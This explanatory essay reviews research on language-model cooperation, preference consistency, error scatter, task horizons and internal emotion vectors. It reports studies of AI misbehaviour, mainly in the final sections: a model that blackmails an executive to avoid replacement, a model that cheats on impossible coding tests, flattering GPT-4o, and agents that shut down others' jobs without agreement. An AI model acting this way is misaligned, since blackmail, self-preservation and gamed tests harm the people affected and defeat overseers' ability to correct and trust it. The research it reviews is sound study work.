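In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. In the group with sanctions, each member would finish a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed the maximum, and with 40 if nobody contributed. Copies of Llama 3.3, which answers directly, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of a possible 20, about as much as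 people had in an earlier experiment. Copies of the reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4.

The strangest result came from o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. It contributed 12.6 tokens on average but finished with only 37 a round, less than the 40 it could have had if nobody in the group with sanctions had contributed or punished anyone. It used punishment more, relative to reward, than any other model, and each punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. The result was bad for the players whether they were selfish or generous, though it comes from a single run.

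Later experiments don't support a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the most cooperative models cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Four of Anthropic's leading models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, its generation or whether it could reason. Tewolde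 and colleagues found that a Claude model defected in their single-round games, perhaps because they had told it to consider only its own points.

Tewolde and colleagues also measured how much their four mechanisms helped. They scored each group of players on a scale from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. They then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most:

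| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, switching drove out the more cooperative models, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, switching made cooperation almost universal. The models' written reasons for their choices mostly concerned their own payoffs and the game's stable strategies. Reputation produced much less cooperation than the theory allows. When partners changed, models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record.

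These results count against the claim that only shared feeling can hold a group together, since players told to be selfish cooperated under the right rules. But the players were language models, which learn from human writing full of human norms, so they were not purely rational, selfish agents.

### Separate agents for separate people

Personal assistants will more often compete over a calendar or a budget than play a game with explicit payoffs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other and 7% for teams that could not.

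Greed doesn't explain much of this gap. The Opus 5 agents never shut down each other's jobs without agreement. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models shut down jobs without agreement several times per session, and those sessions usually scored higher than others. A bigger problem was that no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. In larger teams many agents did nothing, and with GPT-5.6-sol the share that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent to direct the others, teams of Claude models did better at every size.

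In another setting, assistants placed shared orders or made group bookings, and one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. In at least 94% of cases somebody sent the request to the agent that paid, but that agent had read it before paying in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 sessions with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded. When rerun without the rule, 46% succeeded.

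At a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents found urgent appointments for 70.5% of patients without leaving anyone else unbooked. Instructions such as "book before ending the call" raised this to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without such instructions. Ordinary procedures were enough to produce this improvement, though a feeling of loyalty to the group might also have led agents to take more responsibility for it.

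### What went wrong in these experiments

Only a few of the failures look like failures of rationality. The high-reasoning o3-mini players left everyone worse off, including themselves. De Melo and colleagues found another example with a *harmony game*, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever its partner does. Better reasoning produced more cooperation in this game. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did.

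Defecting in a single round, by contrast, is the right answer for a model told to maximise its own points. Li and Shirado gave their models no such goal, and didn't tell them in advance that the ten-round game would repeat. When o1 kept its points, it was assuming that it should value its own earnings, not making a mistake in calculation.

Training probably shapes that assumption. The differences between companies suggest this, as does Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept contributing even when it reasoned at length. Developers can apparently make a model fairly generous without giving it anything like BayesAct's emotional map. But in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, generous models lose ground when others can exploit them freely. Generosity that came from emotion would have the same weakness unless the agents could recognise and avoid exploiters.

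The largest improvements came from institutions, meaning rules, contracts, and people or programs whose job is to coordinate. But somebody has to set these up, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents that form on their own won't always have a team leader. An agent's built-in dispositions matter most in such groups. They could be emotional, but they could also be a goal that counts other people's interests or a habit of checking with others before acting.

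The case for emotional ties is strongest when a person has no contract with a machine, no record of its behaviour and no way to read its code. The person will probably judge the machine by its manner, as people judge one another, but this is poor evidence of what it will do because an untrustworthy machine can easily act friendly. Early humans also lacked courts and written records, but their manner was better evidence because their faces and voices were harder to control.

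## What the evolution of emotion implies for machines

Hoey and MacKinnon take their history of emotion from the sociologist Jonathan Turner, who tries to explain how human faces and voices came to reveal so much. In their retelling, other simians forced early apes into the forest canopy about 25 million years ago. Permanent groups were hard to keep together in three dimensions, so the apes became promiscuous and formed no lasting bonds. The canopy was also too complicated for them to model in detail, so they developed approximations. About 10 million years ago, a changing climate forced the early hominids onto the savannah. Flat ground was simpler to model, but predators made it dangerous to be alone, and the approximations grew into an emotional language.

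Turner's own version emphasizes instincts more. In his 2021 book, excerpted at length in michaelgheller's *Weak Ties & Families, supercharged by emotions, big brains, language, culture*, he argues that monkeys inherit strong instincts for living in groups, while great apes inherit little more than the tie between mother and young and a sense of who belongs to the wider community. Apes on open ground therefore had no instinct for forming the groups they needed. Stronger emotions made up for the missing instinct, and Turner thinks this happened before speech evolved.

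### Checking the dates

Monkeys had probably not yet displaced apes by the first date. *Geologically calibrated mammalian tree and its correlation with global events* uses an African fossil about 25 million years old to date the group that contains both apes and Old World monkeys. The two lines had barely separated by then, and African sites from the next several million years contain more kinds of ape than of monkey.

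The second date looks too early. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Fossils suggest an older split. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum of 7.2 million years if *Sahelanthropus*, an early ape from Chad that probably walked upright, belongs to either line. By any of these estimates, the apes of 10 million years ago could have been ancestors of both chimpanzees and humans.

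The first hominins (members of the human line) don't seem to have lived on grassland, although it was already spreading in Africa. According to *Dart and the Taung juvenile*, researchers agree on few points, but one is that hominins almost certainly didn't emerge in open grassland. The earliest ones probably ate fruit and leaves and spent much of their time in trees. *Oldest Evidence of Toolmaking Hominins in a Grassland-Dominated Ecosystem* describes repeated hominin activity at a grassland site in Kenya, but only about 2 million years ago.

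Moving the savannah part of the story to that period would fix much of what is wrong with it. Hominins were eating more meat then, and *Theoretical and Methodological Approaches to Ecological Changes, Social Behaviour* links this change to emotions that made it easier to share food and care for the injured. The part about approximations is harder to fix, because fossils preserve teeth and limbs but don't show how an animal represented its companions.

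### From human groups to mixed groups

Hoey and MacKinnon infer from the survival of emotional language that it is useful. From this they infer that it is useful in human groups, and then that it is also useful in groups that include machines.

A trait can last without being useful. Men, for example, have nipples because embryos of both sexes start from the same plan. Emotion is probably too elaborate to have lasted that way, so it is fairly safe to infer that it does something useful, but we can't tell what from its age. As *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* explains, humans share the brain circuits that process emotion with other mammals, including many that don't live in groups. Fear would be useful even to an animal that lived alone.

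There is better evidence that some emotions help human groups. In *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, Tomasello (2023) reviews experiments that compare people with other great apes and concludes that people have a distinctive set of social motives and emotions, including a sense of fairness, guilt, shame and loyalty to a group. People also cooperate far more than other apes do, and one would expect these emotions to help.

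The argument is weakest where it moves from hominins to machines. In Turner's account, emotion made up for things early hominins lacked, and machines needn't lack them. A designer can program a machine to work in a group, much as monkeys inherit an instinct for it, and language models learn language before anything else. Turner would reply that language isn't enough, because rules have no force unless breaking them is painful, and guilt and shame make it painful. But developers can penalise a machine for breaking rules during training, and this can change its behaviour whether or not it feels guilty.

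In a group of people and machines, the people would still use emotional signals, but a machine could understand and use them without relying on emotion to plan.

### Whether cooperative groups outlast others

Hoey and MacKinnon's claim that groups survive better if they solve social dilemmas is plausible for whole groups, but selection also acts inside them.

Suppose one group of 100 has 80 cooperators and another has 20. Everyone starts with enough food for one child. Each cooperator gives up that food to produce enough for five children, which the whole group shares equally. In the first group, everyone receives enough for four children, so cooperators have four children and defectors, who kept their own food, have five. In the second group, cooperators have one and defectors have two.

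The cooperative group has 420 children and the other has 180. If children take after their parents, cooperators have risen from 50% of the population to about 57%. But their share has fallen within both groups, from 80% to 76% in the first and from 20% to 11% in the second. If the groups stay separate, defectors will eventually take over both. Cooperators keep their gains only if they regularly regroup with one another, or if something stops defectors from profiting.

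Anger and shame may help people cooperate. Ants cooperate without them, in colonies of close relatives that coordinate largely by chemical signals, so the survival of cooperative groups is not evidence for emotion in particular. Cooperation within a group can also harm everyone else. Companies that fix prices have solved a social dilemma among themselves at their customers' expense, and a group of machines could likewise cooperate in ways that harm people.

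### When selection favours cooperating without thinking

In 2016, Adam Bear and David Rand published a model of how reflexes and deliberation might evolve together. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends it. Agents meet in pairs, and an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 4. A fraction p of the meetings have later consequences, such as a lost reputation, so cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates too. The rest are one-off dilemmas in which defecting is always better for the agent. An agent can act on reflex, responding the same way in both kinds of meeting, or give up some of its payoff to think and find out which kind it is in. The amount it gives up varies at random between 0 and 1.

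Selection favours one of two strategies, depending on p, the probability that the dilemma is repeated. If p is below about 0.3, the winning agents always defect and never think. If p is higher, they cooperate by reflex, but think whenever doing so would reduce their payoff by less than 1 − p, and defect if they find that the dilemma is one-off.

At p = 0.5, such an agent thinks half the time, so it cooperates in half of the one-off dilemmas. If the maximum effort required for thinking fell from 1 to 0.5, the agent would always think and never cooperate in a one-off dilemma, though it would still cooperate wherever doing so benefited it. In this model, generosity to strangers is a side effect of saving effort on thinking, and a superintelligence that could think with very little effort would lose that generosity.

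Thinking also has to be accurate. Bear and colleagues consider agents whose thinking correctly identifies whether a meeting has later consequences 90% of the time. Suppose 80 of every 100 meetings have later consequences, and partners cooperate in all of those. An agent that always acted on its thinking would save 1 point in each of 18 of the 20 one-off dilemmas, but lose 3 points in each of the 8 other meetings it misjudged. It would be 6 points worse off than an agent that cooperated by reflex, even if thinking took no effort. At 99% accuracy, it would be about 17 points better off.

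In the original model, agents that defect by reflex but cooperate after thinking cannot evolve. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that this result depends on how the payoff lost to thinking varies, and that such agents can evolve under other assumptions. Suppose thinking always lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 and a fifth of meetings have later consequences. If everyone thinks, everyone cooperates in those meetings and gains 3 each time. Thinking then adds an average of 0.6 per meeting, more than the 0.1 it takes away, so nobody gains by giving it up. Thinking that takes little effort can therefore support cooperation that benefits the agent, as well as undermine cooperation that does not.

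How agents learn also affects when they deliberate and cooperate. Agents in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) adjusted their behaviour according to the rewards they received, somewhat as machines do in training. They deliberated more often than agents in related models. Having few partners made it harder for reflexive cooperation to take hold, the reverse of earlier findings.

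### When slow thinking loses the meal

*Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) models the disadvantage of thinking as lost time. Automatic agents reach food first and eat it at once. Controlled agents are slower, but they ration what they find to last until they expect to find more. Rationing gives them more benefit from the same amount of food, because each extra mouthful is worth less than the last.

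If both kinds find food one step in five, an automatic agent averages 0.17 units of fitness a step and a controlled agent 0.57, under one of the settings Toupo and colleagues use for how quickly extra food loses its value. If automatic agents are so much faster that a lone controlled agent among them finds food only one step in fifty, the controlled agent averages 0.12 against their 0.17 and dies out. A lone automatic agent among controlled ones averages 0.33 against their 0.57, so whichever kind is common stays common. If the speed advantage is the same but food is plentiful enough to find every other step, a lone automatic agent among controlled ones averages 0.83 against their 0.77, so controlled agents can no longer take over completely. Depending on the starting mix, automatic agents either take over or coexist with controlled ones.

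In this model, controlled agents that lost no time by thinking would always win unless food turned up at every step. This result seems to favour a superintelligence that calculates everything, provided its rivals are not faster. A machine that plans in a millisecond beats any human reflex but may still lose to one that reacts in a microsecond, as already happens in financial trading.

Toupo and colleagues also let controlled agents change their surroundings, for example by inventing things that make food more plentiful for everyone. If the surroundings change slowly enough, the population can cycle, with automatic agents repeatedly spreading because of the prosperity that controlled agents created.

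None of these models contains anything like an emotion. The automatic agents just eat quickly, and Bear and Rand's cooperators follow a fixed habit. *Emotional States and Realistic Agent Behaviour*, a 2000 paper by Matthias Scheutz, Aaron Sloman and Brian Logan, describes simulated agents that come closer. Agents of different designs competed for survival, and simple affective states could control an agent surprisingly well in some conditions. Such states can work like hunger, changing how strongly an agent is drawn to food, and they needn't involve any attachment to other agents. They were also tested only against particular rival designs, and a planner with better methods, or thinking that used fewer resources, might have beaten them.

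*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) predicts that any system short of energy will develop fast, low-energy responses to familiar things and slow, high-energy responses to new ones. This prediction too is about speed and effort rather than feeling. If it is right, the energy the system uses per processing cycle should fall into two clusters, which researchers could check.

### Whether people's first impulse is to cooperate

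In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people in a four-person public goods game gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. They proposed, according to *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, that daily life usually rewards cooperation, so people make a habit of it and become selfish only on reflection.

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with a total of 17,647 participants. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 17% in games where acting selfishly earned players more, but made no significant difference where cooperating could be in a player's own interest. Bear and Rand's model predicts this pattern.

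In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues cast doubt on the main evidence by combining results from 21 laboratories that had repeated one of the original experiments. About two thirds of the participants told to hurry missed the deadline. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more of their money than the other group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted everybody. People who manage to answer in time may be more generous to begin with, or may find the game less confusing, so leaving out the rest can create an effect that time pressure didn't cause.

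Other results are mixed. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that tests with improved methods supported the original idea. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, extreme time pressure made people more selfish, perhaps because they need a moment to notice that an unfamiliar game resembles situations in which they normally cooperate.

The most relevant result for Hoey and MacKinnon comes from a 2020 analysis by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues, which covered 82 experiments and 29,315 people. Intuition had a small positive effect on cooperation overall, but no effect was detectable without six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Relying on emotion may therefore promote cooperation even if deciding quickly doesn't. But six experiments are not many, and people told to follow their emotions may guess that the researchers expect them to be kind.

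### What selects machines

A language model first learns to predict human writing. Much of that writing expresses emotion, so the model learns how people express it, whether or not this helps any group. Developers then reward the model for answers that pass automatic checks or that people rate highly. Warmth often raises human ratings but does not help a computer program pass an automatic check.

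User choice tends to have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users complained that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days.

Dogs may be a better guide to this kind of selection than early apes. In 2019, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. An earlier study led by Bridget Waller found that the more often shelter dogs made this movement, the sooner they found homes. The movement makes a dog look sad and childlike, which can win over an adopter whether or not the dog is easy to live with.

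An early hominin that showed loyalty and then deserted its companions might have had to face predators alone, so its signals had to match its behaviour at least some of the time. By contrast, a model trained on ratings of single conversations gets its reward before anyone can find out whether it keeps its promises. Its training favours emotional signals because they please people in the moment, a different reason from the one in Turner's account.

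Developers could choose a test closer to the one early hominins faced. They might reward an AI hospital assistant for how well staff and patients worked together over several months, and penalize it heavily for each promise it broke. Such training could produce something like loyalty, or just a machine that keeps a list of its promises and checks it.

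## What tests of language models show about consistency and emotion

Nobody designed language models to maximise expected utility or have emotions, so any trace of either comes from training. That makes the models a useful test for both sides of the debate. Larger models should choose more consistently than smaller ones if more computing makes agents more rational. And if a machine needs an affective map of the world to deal with people, one might expect capable models to contain something like it.

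### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave a model two descriptions at a time and told it to say which it preferred by replying only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

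A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y and both spreads are 1, the number in brackets is about 0.71, and the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If a model's preferences fit on one scale, utilities fitted to some of its answers should also predict the others.

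These predictions became more accurate as models grew. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cyclic ones. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and the largest models produced one in under 1%. Since the 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, there could still be nearly 207,000 cycles, though many would probably involve outcomes that the model hardly distinguishes.

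Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles as expected utility theory requires. The gap between the utility implied by a model's choices and the utility the theory predicts shrank as models became more capable, including for uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For events like this, the correlation between the gap and a model's score on a general knowledge test was −0.68, so capability accounted for a little under half of the variation in the gap across models.

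Some of the evidence concerns whether models are rational in their internal workings. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and in the largest models it did so almost as well as the fitting procedure. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose.

A further test let the models answer freely, with questions such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Their rankings carried over to a different kind of question, but more than a third of their answers differed from what the rankings predicted.

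### What a forced choice leaves out

A model that can only reply "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, such as the one Thornley's agent has between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. When a test for complete preferences allows only those two replies, a positive result is partly due to the format.

When a model had no firm preference, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome that letter stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging the answers over both orders counts them as an even split, and this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other answers, which is good evidence that the models had no strong preference in these cases. But an even split could also come from a preferential gap. Researchers could test for this by adding a dollar to one option,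 as in Thornley's example. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option in both orders, while a model with a preferential gap might not.

Averaging over both orders also hides a practical weakness, because a real offer usually comes in only one order. A dealer could make "swap the egg for the album" option A in one offer, and "swap the album for the egg and pay $1" option A in the next. A model that always chose "A" between close options would lose a dollar, even though its averaged preferences looked consistent.

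GPT-4o's preferences also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions in the middle of long software records. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that models' answers to surveys about cultural values varied a lot with the format of the questions.

Consistent preferences can also be bad ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. A model whose direct answer contradicts its choices across thousands of comparisons is consistent only within one question format.

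In one respect, larger models looked less like ideal agents. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and other sums up to five years later. Larger models' answers were a better fit for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount the future this way too, which can lead them to reverse their decisions.

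Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $100 now to $108 next month, because 108/1.1 is only about 98. But it prefers $108 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, because 108/2.3 is about 47 and 100/2.2 is about 45. After a year, it will want the $100 instead, and a dealer could charge it for both decisions. An agent that discounted by the same percentage every month would never reverse its choice, so these language models seem to have acquired this human inconsistency as they became more capable.

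### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A bathroom scale can fail by always reading three kilograms too high, or by giving a different reading every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this distinction to language models. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to another. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

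Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI should behave. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. When they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning.

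Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half for both science questions and software repairs, so question difficulty can't explain the difference.

Longer reasoning may still be a symptom of error-incoherence rather than its cause. A model that has made a mistake might reason for longer because it generates extra steps to correct it. Consistent with this, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The extra variation that Ghosal and colleagues found came from lengthening the reasoning differently, by repeatedly prompting models to continue.

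### Whether larger models scatter more

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task, where they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models improved more quickly at heading for the right point than at following a steady path to it.

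Results about model size are hard to interpret because error-incoherence can rise when a model simply gets better. In the software tasks, the error depends on whether a program passes each of a set of tests. If a model's programs pass a particular test with probability p, the bias squared is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the total error gives an error-incoherence of p for that test. Suppose a better model raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the variance from 0.25 to 0.09, so the model's attempts have become more alike, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%.

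Over many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are distributed, so it doesn't always rise with accuracy. For example, it fell on the easy questions. But some of the increase on hard questions could come from larger models starting to get them right occasionally. The finding about the length of reasoning is less open to this explanation. Error-incoherence rose on questions that models reasoned about for longer, even though their lower accuracy on those questions would by itself tend to push it down.

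Hägele and colleagues suggest that we shouldn't expect models to become steady optimisers without a lot of effort, because almost no system with changing internal states pursues one fixed goal. But rarity alone doesn't show that such systems are hard to train. Systems that play good chess are also very rare, and training can produce them. Developers are already putting great effort into training models that can pursue a goal through long tasks.

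The researchers also say that their tasks had clear right answers that matched what they wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may learn to pursue it reliably, and bias would then come to outweigh scatter in its errors. A model's answers can also vary while its aim stays the same. For example, a system that tried to avoid replacement by flattery on one occasion and by threats on another would look inconsistent to anyone who compared only its words.

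### A steady average made of unsteady answers

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to many short answers, which smooths out differences between the answers. Hägele and colleagues measured those differences, but only as a share of error on tasks with a right answer.

Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a spread of 1. The averages form a consistent ranking. But under the formula for P, a model asked about each pair once would choose the lower-ranked outcome 24% of the time for neighbouring pairs and 8% of the time for the pair furthest apart. If the answers were independent, about one in ten sets of three answers would form a cycle.

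A model may act as if it were rational on average but not in a particular conversation, and a money pump exploits particular trades. Running the model repeatedly and averaging its answers is an easy way to reduce this gap. Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini's answers to science questions and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging 32 answers left about 1/32 of the original variance but did not change the bias.

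This is a modest success for the imagined practitioner, because extra computing can make a model more consistent. It can't remove a mistake that every attempt shares, such as a fixed bias towards lives in one country. It also helps less once an agent acts in the world. For example, a hospital assistant can write thirty-two drafts of its first message to a patient, but it can't redo that message after sending it.

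### Staying on course through longer tasks

The models in both studies are old, and newer ones complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, a rate at which a one-hour horizon would reach 32 hours after twenty months. The article also reports that an update in November 2026 found some abilities still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and conclude that the abilities that matter for AI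 research are also getting harder to measure.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that shows what such growth would mean for reliability. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of ruining a task during each hour's worth of human work. That chance is 50% for an agent with a one-hour horizon and about 2.1% for an agent with a 32-hour horizon. The agent with the longer horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 10 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 28 minutes. Errors can be more frequent if the agent notices and corrects them, but either way it must be far more reliable over long tasks than its predecessors were.

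This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail much less often while its remaining failures become more scattered. The horizon also doesn't distinguish scattered failures from consistent ones. A model that always completes one task and always fails another has a success rate of 50% and, by the measure for software tests, an error-incoherence of 0%. A model that completes each task on half of its attempts has the same success rate but an error-incoherence of 50%.

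The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

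Performance also drops on messier work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the whole result than when a program checks it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

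*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, while Naam's comparison implies about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. The gap may exaggerate the models' weakness because some tasks employees give them may be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses.

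Hägele and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to variance that builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. In a programming task with tests, the agent can correct its mistakes by running its code and trying again. A conversation with a frightened patient has no such test, and the agent can learn something from the patient's reaction only after it has spoken. Long time horizons on software are therefore good evidence that machines can stay consistent when they can check their work, but weaker evidence that they can do so in ordinary social life.

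### Patterns for 171 emotions

Something like an affective map exists inside at least one capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each word or part of a word. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity that goes with one emotion.

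The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said they had taken Tylenol and their pain was gone. The "terrified" vector was more strongly active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the messages were otherwise identical.

The emotion vectors differed most in whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, which accounted for 26% of the variation. The next difference was roughly how intense the emotion is, which accounted for another 15%. These resemble two of Osgood's three dimensions, goodness and activity. This is somewhat encouraging for Hoey and MacKinnon, because nobody gave the model a dictionary of sentiments. But Sofroniew and colleagues don't find it surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words might reveal the same structure. The two dimensions also leave out more than half of the variation, so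 keeping only those would discard much of what the model had learned about emotion.

### What changing the patterns did

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's internal activity or subtracted them from it, a technique called *steering*. They began with the model's preferences among 64 activities. It strongly preferred being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, with formatting data into tables in between. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by an average of 212 points, enough to raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points, enough to cut a 50% chance to about 15%.

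The largest changes came in a test for blackmail. The model played an AI assistant that learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it. It also learns that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised too often that it was in a test. A small amount of steering had these effects in one scenario:

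| Change to the model's activity | Attempts that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the feeling is good or bad. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, and so it lost its only leverage. In Frank's example, Jones's anger deters thieves because they know about it beforehand. Kyle had no warning of the model's anger, so it achieved nothing.

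Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector tended to become more active as attempts failed, somewhat like the signal that Omohundro thinks a limited mind needs when a line of thought stops being productive. Here the signal led to cheating, which rose from about 5% of attempts when the researchers subtracted the vector to about 70% when they added it. Adding the "calm" vector reduced cheating.

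Adding the "desperate" vector could make the model cheat without showing any desperation in what it wrote. This is a difficulty for Hoey and MacKinnon, who expect others to notice when emotional signals are false. A person who read only the model's calm explanation would have missed the warning, but its developers can measure the vector directly, which may give them better evidence than any face or tone of voice. Stanford University's Luo Lab suggests that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models.

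### Where the patterns come from

The vectors seem to come mainly from human writing. Representing emotion helps a model predict text, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Sofroniew and colleagues found similar patterns in the model before and after it was trained as an assistant, though this training made it gloomier and more reflective, and less playful and enthusiastic. The same vectors respond to fictional characters, the user and the assistant, and the researchers found no set specific to the model itself.

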